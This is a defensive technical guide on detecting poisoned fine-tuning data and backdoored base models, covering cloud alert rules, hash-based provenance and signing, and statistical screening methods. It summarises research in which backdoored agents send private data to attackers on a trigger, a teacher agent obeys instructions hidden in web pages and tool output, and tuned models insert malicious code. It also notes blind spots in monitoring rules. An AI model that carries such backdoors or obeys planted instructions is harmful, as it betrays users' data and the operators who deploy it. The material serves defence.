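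The rule does not test for trust, despite the word "Untrusted" in its name. It raises an alert every time one of the four actions succeeds, including when the retailer's most senior engineer deploys an approved model. Elastic suggests exempting approved automatic pipelines to reduce unneeded alerts, but the rule then gives no warning if an employee releases a poisoned model through one of those pipelines.

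### Rules for things that have not happened before

Another way to reduce noise is to raise an alert only when something is new. Elastic calls this a "new terms" rule. According to *New terms rules*, it takes a value from each matching log entry, such as the username, and checks whether it appeared in an earlier period called the history window. The rule can also check a combination of up to three values, such as a familiar user signing in to a familiar computer for the first time.

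Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Agent or Action Group Manipulation* (2026) applies this to agents that run on Bedrock. The rule covers eight actions that change a deployed agent, such as rewriting its instructions or directing users to a different version. It raises an alert when one of these actions succeeds and the user, role or program that AWS recorded as performing it had performed none of the eight in the previous seven days. If an engineer who has made no such changes in the past week rewrites an agent's instructions on Monday, the rule raises an alert. It doesn't raise another when the engineer directs users to a different version on Wednesday, even if the engineer has never done that before.

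The length of the window greatly affects the number of alerts. Suppose four engineers at the retailer each change an agent once every two weeks. With a seven-day window, they look new every time, so the rule produces 104 alerts a year. With a 30-day window, it would produce only four, one for each engineer's first change. According to Elastic's own guide, windows of one to seven days may cause more false alarms, so seven days seems short for a company that rarely changes its agents. Palo Alto Networks' *Unusual AWS SageMaker notebook access* describes a first-time detector with a 30-day baseline for SageMaker, the AWS service for building and training models. Even with this longer baseline, Palo Alto Networks grades the alert as only "informational".

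Anyone who adopts a published rule should read its code as well as its description. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Knowledge Base or RAG Data Source Tampering* (2026) covers changes to the documents a model looks up when it answers questions. The rule is described as detecting the first time an identity makes such a change, but its code checks for the first change by anyone in the cloud account in seven days. If anyone at the retailer updated those documents on Monday, a thief using a different identity in the same account on Tuesday might not trigger an alert. The rule also misses documents that are added or deleted directly until someone turns on logging for those actions, which AWS leaves off by default.

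### From log entry to triage

Suppose the retailer trains its assistant on its own servers and imports the finished model into Bedrock. One morning, the import rule produces an alert from this log entry, shown here with simplified field names:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | CreateModelImportJob |
| Outcome | Success |
| Identity | support-model-release |
| Access key | Long-lived |
| Network address | 203.0.113.50 |
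| Software | AWS library for Python |
| Location of the model | A storage folder called returns-assistant-final |

The rule for long-lived keys also raises an alert, because nobody has used this key from this address in the past 10 days.

The analyst starts with the identity, which belongs to the retailer's release program. That program normally uses temporary credentials, so the long-lived key is odd, though it could be left over from when an engineer first set up the program. The analyst then finds a change request for a new version of the assistant, which makes an innocent explanation more likely. But the release was common knowledge in the company, so the request doesn't show that this import is the one it describes.

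Next the analyst checks who owns the storage folder. The analyst can't rely on its name, because anyone can call a folder returns-assistant-final. If the folder belongs to an AWS account that nobody at the retailer recognises, the import is probably an attack. If the retailer owns the folder, the analyst still needs to compare the file's hash with the one recorded after training, since an employee or a thief could have replaced the file.

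Elastic also recommends looking at what happened before and after the import. If someone used the same key to list the retailer's models a few minutes earlier, they may have been exploring an unfamiliar account. Later requests to the new model would show whether any application had started using it.

If the folder is the retailer's, the hash matches, and the engineer responsible confirms that the release program moved to a new machine that morning, the analyst can close the alert and ask the engineer to replace the long-lived key. If the folder belongs to a stranger, Elastic advises disabling the model, stopping applications from calling it, and disabling the key. Speed matters because the rule is triggered only by successful actions, so the import job has already started when the alert arrives.

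### The missing rule for fine-tuning jobs

The import rule covers a model's arrival or deployment, but not the fine-tuning job that might have poisoned the model. On Bedrock, that job begins with a different event, which AWS's *CreateModelCustomizationJob* documents. No openly published rule appears to cover the creation of fine-tuning jobs in general on Bedrock, SageMaker, Azure or Google's Vertex AI, though there may be one in the large public collections for Sigma, Splunk, Microsoft Sentinel or Google SecOps.

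In October 2026, detection.fyi, a website that collects detection rules, listed 17 Elastic rules for Bedrock. They cover agents, keys, access policies and disabled logs, among other things, but not the start of a fine-tuning job. Datadog, which like Elastic sells monitoring software, has a rule for refused attempts to use long-lived keys to discover models and training jobs. That rule would not detect someone starting a job.

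Elastic's rule *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal* is a partial exception for SageMaker. It covers the event that starts a training job, but raises an alert only if the submitter gives the job a set of permissions that the submitter has not used in the past seven days. Elastic designed the rule to catch people who use a job to gain extra permissions, and a poisoned job with the usual permissions would not trigger it.

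None of the alerts Microsoft lists for Azure mentions the creation of a fine-tuning job. Graeber gives a search for uploads of training files, which normally come before a job, but none for the job itself. On Vertex AI, Google Cloud's *Persistence* describes a built-in alert for administrative actions that an identity has never taken before or hasn't taken for a while. This might cover a first tuning job, but Google doesn't list the actions that count. Google rates the alert as low severity.

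Commercial products may do better. Securonix's *Threat Detection for AI for Enhanced Security Monitoring* advertises detection policies for "model fine-tuning and data-source changes". Palo Alto Networks has a low-severity alert for changes to an AI dataset, which it links to model poisoning.

A company could fill much of the gap itself. On Bedrock, it could write a "new terms" rule that tracks the identity behind each CreateModelCustomizationJob event, with a history window longer than the usual time between its jobs. The submitter must specify the base model and the location of the training data, which would give an analyst a good place to start. If the retailer fine-tunes only four times a year, it doesn't need a history window, because it can raise an alert for every job and have someone check each one.

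### Trusted accounts, patient attackers and privacy

A stolen five-year-old account with a verified owner and 50 harmless jobs would pass every check of the customer's record. Unfamiliar addresses and software may still reveal the thief, unless the thief is working through the owner's computer. Restricting who may fine-tune limits the number of accounts that can do this damage.

An attacker can also weaken these signals by waiting until a new account is old. First-time rules have a related weakness, which Elastic's *AWS EC2 CreateKeyPair by New Principal from Non-Cloud AS Organization* describes for a rule about another AWS service. After the first alert, the rule does not alert on the same identity again until its earlier activity drops out of the history window. An analyst who wrongly dismisses the first alert may therefore not get another for some time, so it is worth checking everything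 else the identity has done before closing an alert.

Better identification also reduces honest people's privacy. Verification can mean giving a company a passport photo and a selfie. For safety identifiers, OpenAI advises customers to send a hash of a user's email address instead of the address itself. This helps, but anyone who already knows the address can compute the same hash and recognise the user, unless the retailer mixes in a secret value first. The identifier has to stay the same over time to be useful, so it also links a user's requests.

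Perhaps the biggest limitation is that nobody seems to have published how often any of these signals catches a malicious fine-tuning job. Even false alarm rates are poorly documented. Of the 17 Bedrock rules on detection.fyi, 10 are labeled "Noise: Unknown", including the import rule. A company can estimate its own false alarm rate by running a rule over a few months of old logs. The detection rate is much harder to estimate, because the company probably has no confirmed attacks to test the rule on.

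## Tracing where training data and base models came from

When a trusted employee submits data that an outsider has poisoned, the employee's record looks normal, so the retailer has to check where the data came from and whether anyone changed it along the way. It should also check the base model, which may already contain a backdoor.

### How to record provenance

Most provenance checks rely on hashes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character string. Adding a full stop to "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" changes the start of its hash from d7a8fbb3 to ef537f25. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

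A manifest is a list of the files in a dataset or model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes one that gives each file's location and hash. For training data, it makes sense to add the source and the person who supplied the file. The retailer's manifest might look like this, with invented hashes:

| File | Source | Added by | Examples | Hash begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
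| chats-2025 | Help-desk export | Analyst | 2,900 | 41d07c9e |
| chats-2026 | Help-desk export | Analyst | 1,900 | b86f25a1 |
| returns-extra | Contractor | Engineer | 200 | 9e3ab470 |

Someone who can edit both a file and the manifest can change the file and then update its hash in the manifest to match. A digital signature makes this much harder to hide. The reviewer uses a secret number, called a private key, to compute a signature from the manifest. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that manifest. Because the manifest contains every file's hash, one signature covers the whole dataset.

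The retailer also needs a log of each change to the data. Suppose the analyst exports 6,200 conversations, runs a script that removes names and card numbers, and runs another that discards 1,400 conversations. For each step, the log should record the hash of the input, the version of the script, the hash of the output and the name of the person who ran it. That should leave 4,800 conversations. If the files contain 4,860, 60 came from somewhere else. The retailer can also rerun a step and compare hashes, as long as the script always produces the same output from the same input.

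*AI Data Security* (2025) recommends an append-only log, where people can add entries but not remove them, and advises that whoever changes the data should sign the new version. The NSA, an American intelligence agency, wrote this guidance with CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

A final record links the hash of the tuned model to the signed manifest, training code, settings and base model. If the base model is open, the retailer can record the hashes of its files. If the model runs only on a provider's servers, the retailer can't hash the weights and must record the exact version name and trust the provider.

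If the retailer learns a year after release that the contractor sold poisoned conversations, it can use this record to look up every model trained on them. Without the record, it probably couldn't identify those models by retraining and comparing weights, because two training runs on the same data often produce slightly different weights.

### A file that changes after approval

Suppose a reviewer reads the contractor's conversations on Tuesday, finds nothing wrong, and signs the manifest. The job starts the next morning.

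| Time | Event | Hash of returns-extra begins |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 15:00 | The reviewer signs the manifest | 9e3ab470 |
| Tuesday, 22:40 | Someone saves a new version of the file | Nobody computes it |
| Wednesday, 09:00 | A script hashes the files before training | 5f08d2c6 |

The file has the same name and still contains 200 conversations, so a quick look would not reveal the change. But its hash no longer matches the manifest, so the script stops the job. The other two files still match, so the analyst has only one file to examine. The NSA's guidance similarly recommends aborting training and auditing the whole database for changes if a data store fails its certificate check at the start of a training run.

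The hashes show that the file changed, but not what changed or why. Even saving the same text with different line endings changes the hash. To find out what changed, the analyst compares the file line by line with the approved copy, which the retailer must have kept, and finds that sixty of the answers are new. The storage log shows which account saved the file at 22:40. The account's owner may have been correcting a misspelled product name, or a thief may have been using the account. Whatever the reason, the new version needs its own approval before training.

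This check can fail if the retailer sets it up carelessly. The script should hash the copy that the training program is about to read, because a match on another copy doesn't show that the training data is unchanged. The people and programs that can edit the data should not be able to replace the approved manifest or sign a new one. The check also can't detect poisoning that happened before the reviewer signed. If the contractor delivered poisoned conversations and the reviewer missed them, every later hash would still match.

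### Web data that changes after someone lists it

Datasets collected from the web have long had this problem on a larger scale. Some of the biggest are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately, so it may have changed since the list's curator looked at it.

The 2023 paper *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, drew attention to split-view poisoning, in which an attacker buys an expired web domain that a dataset still lists and changes its content. People who later download the dataset get the attacker's content instead of what the curator saw. According to the NSA, an attacker could often buy enough of a dataset to poison it effectively for about $1,000. For COYO-700M, a large collection of captioned images, the cost was as low as $60.

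Curators can prevent much of this by publishing a hash of each item along with its address, so that users can discard any item that has changed. However, users also lose items that changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its images.

Frontrunning poisoning exploits datasets built from snapshots taken at predictable times. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its pages twice a month. An attacker can edit a page shortly before the snapshot, so that the copy preserves the edit even if a volunteer reverses it minutes later. The NSA's guidance cites an estimate that attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Hashes don't detect the bad edit, because it is already in the official copy when someone hashes it. The guidance suggests taking snapshots of pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for people to review them before the snapshot.

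Ordinary web crawls are harder to protect because no curator has checked an original version. Developers could trust a fact or caption only if it appears on many separate websites, which would force an attacker to control many of them. The NSA advises organisations that can't vet crawled data properly not to use it until there is a better way to establish trust.

The retailer should download a public dataset once, hash it, keep its own copy and train only on that copy. If a script fetched the latest version before each job, the dataset's owner, or anyone who took over its address, could change the training data between jobs.

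### Poison from suppliers, base models and websites

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways for an outsider to plant a backdoor in an AI agent. The tests used two standard environments: τ-Bench, where agents use software tools to serve simulated customers, including those of an online shop, and WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites. In each attack, the backdoor made the agent send private information to an attacker's server when the trigger appeared.

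The first way was to supply poisoned training data. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 records of successful shop tasks and varying numbers of poisoned ones. The backdoor never worked with 40 poisoned records, worked 1% of the time with 80, and worked 97% of the time with 100. In the web environment, which had about 45,000 records, the backdoor needed at least 225 poisoned records to work at all, and it worked 99% of the time with 454.

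Because of this steep rise, a supplier's second delivery could do far more damage than its first, even if both contain the same number of poisoned examples. The retailer should therefore track everything in a dataset that came from the same supplier instead of judging each delivery separately.

The second way was to supply a base model that already had a backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned poisoned models further on clean data. After up to 5,000 clean examples, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in τ-Bench. It still worked every time in WebArena, even though the clean data there came from the same collection as the original training data. The researchers had poisoned a very high share of the original training data, 50% in one environment and 25% in the other, so a weaker backdoor might fade sooner. Still, the retailer can't assume that fine-tuning on its own clean conversations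 will remove a backdoor from the base model.

Detecting the backdoor afterwards was also difficult. A method that looks for unusual activity related to changes in a model's weights caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks. Finding out who made the base model takes much less work than sorting through that many false alarms.

The third way required no access to the data or the model. Companies often have a strong "teacher" agent carry out tasks and train a cheaper "student" on records of the teacher's actions. The researchers hid instructions in web pages and in the output of a tool, where the teacher would read them. When the teacher obeyed, the record of its mistake became a training example for the student.

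| Environment | Poisoned records | Student obeyed hidden instructions before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 200 of about 4,000 | 17% | 100% |
| WebArena | 1,242 of about 54,000 | 41% | 92% |

The student already had some weakness, but training on the teacher's mistakes made that weakness far worse. Meanwhile, the student went from completing 23% of ordinary τ-Bench tasks to 44%, so its owner would have seen a better agent.

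A basic provenance record would show no problem in this case, because the company collected the data itself, an employee submitted it, and no one altered the files. To trace the poison, the company would need to know which pages the teacher visited and which tools it used for each training example. It could then find every example that involved a suspicious website and remove them together.

The models that the researchers poisoned are now old and had no more than 32 billion parameters, but the larger ones weren't safer. With 200 directly poisoned records in τ-Bench, the backdoor worked 47% of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters and over 99% of the time in those with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Reading the data wouldn't necessarily have helped, since none of the four screening models that Boisvert and colleagues tried caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned records.

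### Cheap backdoors in open models

Anyone can offer a poisoned base model without building one, by downloading an open model, fine-tuning it and publishing the result.

The Russian news report *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) describes a 2026 test by security specialist Katie Paxton-Fear that took about an hour and cost less than $100. Paxton-Fear first trained an open model to write code in a different style, and it kept that style even when told directly to go back. Paxton-Fear then used ten examples to train it to write code with a security hole that could let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. The model regularly produced the flaw, even in response to new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas. Larger models were easier to change than smaller ones.

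Ten examples is far fewer than the 100 needed in τ-Bench, but the two results are hard to compare because Antipov doesn't name the model or give a success rate. Training a model to write one kind of flawed code may also be easier than training in a backdoor that stays inactive until a trigger appears. The test is better evidence that the attack takes little effort than that ten examples are generally enough.

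Other security researchers have had similar results. Antipov reports that David Kaplan, who leads AI security research at the company Origin, made a model that stole data through an email tool while working on drug development, without warning the user. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that behaved normally on every tested task outside Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. When asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of that system, they inserted potentially malicious code every time. Training each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor.

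The attacks that Minnich and colleagues studied can start from a poisoned checkpoint as well as a poisoned dataset, so a company that checks only its training data is still exposed through its base model. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, but Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that the most capable AI agents can detect the unusual edits.

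A hash would often detect such an edit more easily. If an attacker changes a single number in a well-known model and passes it off as the original, its hash won't match the one the publisher released. But if the attacker releases the edited model under a new name as an improved version, there is no earlier hash to compare it with. Many honest developers publish modified models this way, so a company that uses one has to decide whether it trusts whoever modified it.

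Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) acknowledges that there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Semgrep, which sells software for finding security flaws in code, is worried because nobody can yet work out everything a model will do by inspecting its weights, whereas an expert can usually analyse an unfamiliar program that way. A reply on the blog flyingpenguin, *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, argues that this is the wrong comparison and that what matters is a verified history of the model, reproducible training, and evidence of tampering. Both sides want better provenance. A company can detect tampering without understanding the weights, as the reply argues, but Semgrep's worry still applies to a model whose original developer poisoned it.

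### Warning signs

Each of these signs has innocent causes, so the table also suggests what to check next.

| Warning sign | Why it matters | Innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown source | Nobody can explain how the data or model was made | The person who collected it has left | Old tickets, export queries and earlier copies |
| Newly created repository (an online folder for a project's files) | An impostor may be imitating a known publisher | A genuine first release | The publisher's own website |
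| Transferred repository | The new owner gains a trusted name | The project has moved to another organisation | Announcements by the old owner, and changes since the transfer |
| Hash mismatch | Someone changed a file after approval or publication | A corrected typo or an official update | Differences from the approved copy |
| Missing contributor | Nobody can say who wrote or edited some examples | A deleted account, or names removed for privacy | Upload logs and the supplier's own records |
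| Unexplained late addition | The new examples may have avoided review | A team asked for more examples at the last minute | Who asked for them, when and why |

A hash mismatch is the clearest of these signs because it proves that the file differs from the approved one. The others require judgement, and some are common in good data. For example, hobbyists create new repositories every day, and many companies have old files whose origin nobody remembers.

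Several weak signs together deserve more attention than any one of them alone. If an engineer adds 60 conversations the evening before a fine-tuning job, from a repository that is three days old and has no named author, the retailer should leave them out until someone can explain them. Losing 60 of 5,000 examples would rarely make the assistant noticeably worse.

### Tools and guidance in 2026

Until recently, a company that wanted to sign a model had to invent its own method. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, then announced a free tool that can sign models of any size and format (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The group later turned the signature format into a standard, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

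An OMS signature is stored in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. It covers a manifest with the hash of every file in the bundle, which can include weights, settings and datasets. A company can sign with its own keys or use Sigstore, a service that connects a signature to an online identity so the signer doesn't have to manage a long-lived key. When verifying the model, the user should specify whose signature to expect, such as Meta's, because a signature from someone else can also be valid.

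Some large publishers already use the standard. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The OpenSSF has also worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, on a prototype that signs models automatically when developers upload them. This would make signing much more common because developers wouldn't have to do anything extra. However, the prototype would presumably also sign a model that a thief uploads from a stolen account.

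A signature covers the finished files but doesn't necessarily describe how the model was made. In 2025, Maruseac and colleagues still listed information about training data sources as a future addition to OMS. A GitHub post by ralphbean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, distinguishes a model signature from two other records that can accompany it:

| Record | What it covers | What it can't establish |
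|---|---|---|
| Model signature | Who signed the files, and whether they have changed since | Whether the training data was clean |
| Build provenance | How the model was built | Whether its inputs were safe |
| Bill of materials | The datasets, base models and software that went into it | Whether the list is complete and honest |

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of a program's components. If one component turns out to be dangerous, a company can search its SBOMs to find every product that contains it. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published in July 2026 with the NSA and agencies from other countries, sets out what an SBOM should contain for software in general.

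In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published additional minimum elements for AI systems, in seven groups that include models, datasets and security. For each model, the list should give a hash, the method used to compute it, and the model's lineage, such as the earlier model it was fine-tuned from. The list should also name the model's producers, who may include the company that did the fine-tuning. For the retailer's assistant, it would name both the provider and the retailer.

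The G7 elements are voluntary, and *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that they are likely to change as AI develops. A customer can still ask a supplier for the list in a contract, and if the supplier can't name its base model or datasets, that is a useful warning.

The NSA's 2025 guidance advises companies to verify a dataset before storing it, sign it on arrival, and consider requiring suppliers to certify that it contains no known compromised data. This certification has limited value because a supplier can honestly provide it for a dataset containing poison it has not discovered.

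The guidance's suggestion to outnumber a few poisoned examples with clean data, so that the model "forgets" them, now looks unsafe. Extra clean data did little to weaken the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, and it sometimes strengthened those that Clarke and colleagues studied. If the retailer doubts the contractor's 200 conversations, it should remove them, because collecting thousands more good ones may not help.

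### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed particular files and that nobody has changed them since. The files may still be harmful, because an attacker can sign a poisoned model and an honest publisher can sign one without knowing that it is poisoned.

Trusted publishers also get hacked. Feedbagel's *Microsoft open source packages compromised with credential-stealing malware targeting AI coding agents* reports one such attack. A company that checked only whether the packages came from Microsoft could have installed the malware.

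Semgrep cites a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson about compilers, the programs that turn the code people write into code a computer can run. Thompson described a compiler that secretly added a backdoor to the programs it produced, including new versions of itself. Someone could read every line of its source code and find nothing wrong, because the backdoor came from the older compiler used to build it. A fine-tuned model can inherit a backdoor from its base model in the same way, even if the retailer has checked every conversation and every hash matches.

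## Screening the training examples

A correctly signed file can still contain poison, so the retailer also has to examine the 5,000 conversations. It can start with checks of the wording, which take little compute, and move on to calculations inside a trained copy of the model.

### Content classifiers

A content classifier is a model trained to recognise harmful text. It scores one example at a time in several categories, such as violence or hate, and the defender flags any example that scores above a chosen limit. This takes little enough computing power for a provider to screen every uploaded file, and it works fairly well on openly harmful data. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), the classifier Llama Guard flagged 87 of 100 openly harmful examples, but only 7 of another 100 harmful examples, which the researchers had reworked.

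Classifiers tend to miss poisoned examples that contain nothing offensive, such as a conversation that sends a customer to a fraudulent payment page. *GradShield* (2026) compared scores from OpenAI's moderation tool across several datasets, and the scores did not separate a dataset of implicitly harmful examples from ordinary ones at all.

A classifier can also miss poisoned examples and flag harmless ones. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) ran the same tool on several attack datasets, and it flagged nothing in most of them. In one dataset, where 1% of the examples were poisoned, it flagged none of the poisoned examples but did flag others, including a harmless passage about the fear of death. Checking examples one at a time cannot be enough, because a harmful dataset can consist entirely of examples that each look harmless, as Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025)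 argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*.

### Duplicates, patterns and word counts

The next group of checks looks for things that many examples have in common. To find exact duplicates, a program converts each conversation to lowercase, removes the punctuation, hashes the result and looks for matching hashes. To find near-duplicates, it measures how many short runs of words two conversations share. The program then lists groups of similar conversations. An attacker who needs dozens of poisoned examples may write them all from one template. Customer service staff also reuse templates and may send the same reply about late parcels hundreds of times, so someone still has to look at the groups.

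A pattern search looks for something the defender has specified in advance. The retailer could list every web address in its 5,000 answers and check any that it doesn't own. This would expose the fraudulent payment page in minutes if the poisoned answers spell out the address.

Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested pattern searching on 1,200 examples of Python code. Some contained insecure code in place of a secure version that did the same job, with no trigger. A free tool from Semgrep searched them for known security mistakes:

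| Poisoned examples | Poisoned examples found | Harmless examples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 91 |
| 60 | 35 | 80 |
| 240 | 149 | 38 |

The tool missed about two fifths of the poisoned examples each time. When only 60 examples were poisoned, most of the examples it flagged were harmless. It still did better than the statistical methods in the same study.

A word count can find a suspicious pattern that nobody specified in advance. The program divides each word's count in the new data by its count in a trusted dataset of similar size. If "periwinkle" appears 50 times in the retailer's new conversations and once in its old ones, the ratio is 50, and the program flags every conversation that contains the word. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of check on a dataset with a known, unusual trigger word. It caught every poisoned example and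 no harmless ones, but it also flagged 3.6% of a different, clean dataset. The check would probably miss a trigger made of everyday words, and it would flag the name of any product that the retailer had just launched.

### Asking a language model to review the dataset

A language model can look for suspicious themes as well as suspicious words. Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 examples, list any themes that seemed suspicious, and then check the whole dataset against that list. In the dataset with the unusual trigger, the model caught every poisoned example. It also flagged 6% of the other examples, partly because some were objectionable for other reasons. In the clean dataset, it flagged 7.8% of the examples. At similar rates, the retailer would have to read 300 to 400 harmless conversations, which one person could do in a few days.

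Reading a sample works better for small datasets than for large ones. If 50 of the retailer's 5,000 conversations were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 10 of them. If the same 50 were hidden among 100,000 conversations, a sample of that size would have a 60% chance of containing none. The second case is realistic because Souly and colleagues found that large datasets need hardly more poisoned examples than small ones. The reviewer would need to read a larger sample or have several models read different parts of the data.

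The reviewing model also does better when it is told what to look for. On a dataset about Israeli dishes that was meant to change a model's behaviour more broadly, the word count caught nothing. A language model caught every poisoned example, but only after the researchers described the attack to it. Even with a description of the attack, the language model caught no more than 6% of a newer kind of poison. The word count also caught no more than 6%, and the poison went undetected by the two statistical methods described next. An agent can question the tuned model as well as read the examples.

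### Spectral signatures

The remaining methods use numbers from inside a model. A provider can read them, but the customer of a hosted model usually can't, so the retailer would need the provider's help or an open model.

When a model processes a conversation, it computes a long list of numbers, called a representation, at each layer. Similar conversations tend to have similar representations. In 2018, Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry used this similarity to find poisoned pictures in the training data of image classifiers. They reasoned that a trigger gives the poisoned examples a shared feature that other examples lack, so the poisoned examples' representations should be shifted in the same direction. They called the resulting statistical trace a spectral signature.

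To look for one, the defender trains a model on the suspect data and records the representation of every training example. The score of example i is

s_i = ((r_i − m) · v)²

Here r_i is the example's representation, m is the average of all the representations, and v is the direction, of length 1, in which the representations vary most. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, which gives the example's distance from the average along that direction. Squaring this distance treats both sides of the average alike.

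This invented example shows the calculation with five representations of two numbers each, though real representations have thousands. The average of the five is (10, 10), and they vary most in the direction (0.6, 0.8).

| Conversation | Representation | Minus the average | Distance along v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | (−6, −8) | −10 | 100 |
| B | (3, 9) | (−7, −1) | −5 | 25 |
| C | (11, 3) | (1, −7) | −5 | 25 |
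| D | (10, 10) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| E | (22, 26) | (12, 16) | 20 | 400 |

For conversation E, the distance is 12 × 0.6 + 16 × 0.8 = 20, and its square is 400. E has by far the highest score, so the defender would read it first.

The method only ranks the examples, so one will rank first even if all the data is clean. E might be poisoned, or it might be the only conversation in Spanish. If the greatest variation in the retailer's data is between short and long replies, the method will mostly find long replies. A few dozen poisoned examples among thousands may also be too few to determine the direction of greatest variation.

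Improta tried spectral signatures on three small code models. On clean data, the method wrongly flagged 10% of the examples. In its best result, with 20% of the data poisoned, it found a quarter of the poisoned examples, and half of what it flagged was harmless. With 5% of the data poisoned, 86% of the examples it flagged for the same model were harmless. The test was hard because the poisoned examples had no trigger to give them a common feature. The models were also tiny by current standards, so the results may be a poor guide to how well the method finds ordinary backdoors in large models.

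### Activation clustering

Activation clustering, introduced in 2018, starts from the same kind of data but sorts the examples into groups. It is based on the idea that a model processes poisoned examples differently from clean ones. For example, a model might use the details of the order to answer most questions about refunds, but respond to the trigger when a question is poisoned. This difference should appear in the model's activations, the numbers that its internal units produce.

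The defender trains a model on the suspect data, records the last hidden layer's activations for each example, and compresses them to a few numbers, such as 10. A program then picks two starting points and assigns each example to the nearer one. It moves each point to the middle of its group, then repeats the assigning and moving until the groups stop changing. The defender treats the smaller group as suspicious, assuming that most of the data is clean.

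This procedure always produces two groups, even when none of the examples are poisoned. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which deals with medical imaging, therefore flags the smaller group only if it contains at most 35% of the examples. This keeps the method from flagging a group in every clean dataset, but some false alarms remain. In Improta's tests on clean code, one version of clustering wrongly flagged 61% of the examples, while another flagged 1% with the same model. A defender who has no labelled poisoned examples to test on can't easily tell which version to trust.

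More recent methods group, or cluster, the examples by their gradients. An example's gradient is a list of how training on that example would change each of the model's weights. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared two clustering methods with their own, which doesn't use clustering. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, on four sets of questions and answers, with four kinds of backdoor and 10% of the examples poisoned. The last column is calculated from the detection scores they report.

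| Method | What it uses | Poisoned examples found | Flagged examples that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | Clusters of representations | 98–100% | 19–55% |
| GraCeFul | Clusters of gradients | 89–100% | About 100% |
| GradSentry | How spread out each gradient is | 100% | 54–100% |

GradSentry breaks each gradient down into its 16 strongest directions and calculates the share p_j of the total strength that lies in each. The example's score is

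H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_16 log p_16) / log 16

H is 0 if all the strength lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16. Poisoned examples tended to score higher. The proposed explanation is that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, whereas from a poisoned one the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and answer. Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so the retailer's 5,000 conversations would take about four minutes at most.

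GradSentry scores each example separately, so it doesn't depend on the poison forming a group. It found all the poison at every level from 1% to 90% of the data. The clustering methods did much worse when poison was rare, and also when it made up more than half of the data, since the smaller group was then the clean one. When 5% or less of the data was poisoned, roughly 30% of the examples GradSentry flagged were harmless, but the flagged set was still small enough to read.

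These are the best results of any method so far, but the test was easy in one respect, because every poisoned answer ended with the same words telling the user to click on a malicious link. A search for repeated phrases would probably have found most of these answers too. The results don't show how well the method would find poison with varied, ordinary-looking answers.

### Influence functions

Spectral signatures and clustering look for examples that are unusual. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular answer. The most direct way to measure this would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changed, but the retailer would have to do that 5,000 times. An influence function estimates the result without retraining, using the formula

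I = −g_answer · H⁻¹ g_example

Here g_example is the gradient of the training example, g_answer is the gradient of the answer under investigation, and H is the Hessian, a table of how the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. (This H is unrelated to GradSentry's score.) The Hessian corrects for the loss being much more sensitive to some weights than to others. A large negative I means that giving the example more emphasis in training would make the answer more likely.

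For a large model, the Hessian is too big to compute, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. Without it, the calculation is the dot product of two gradients. Suppose the assistant has sent a customer to a fraudulent page, and the gradient of that answer is (2, 1). A training conversation with the gradient (3, 1) scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, so it pushed the model towards the bad answer. One with the gradient (1, −2) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0, so it had no effect.

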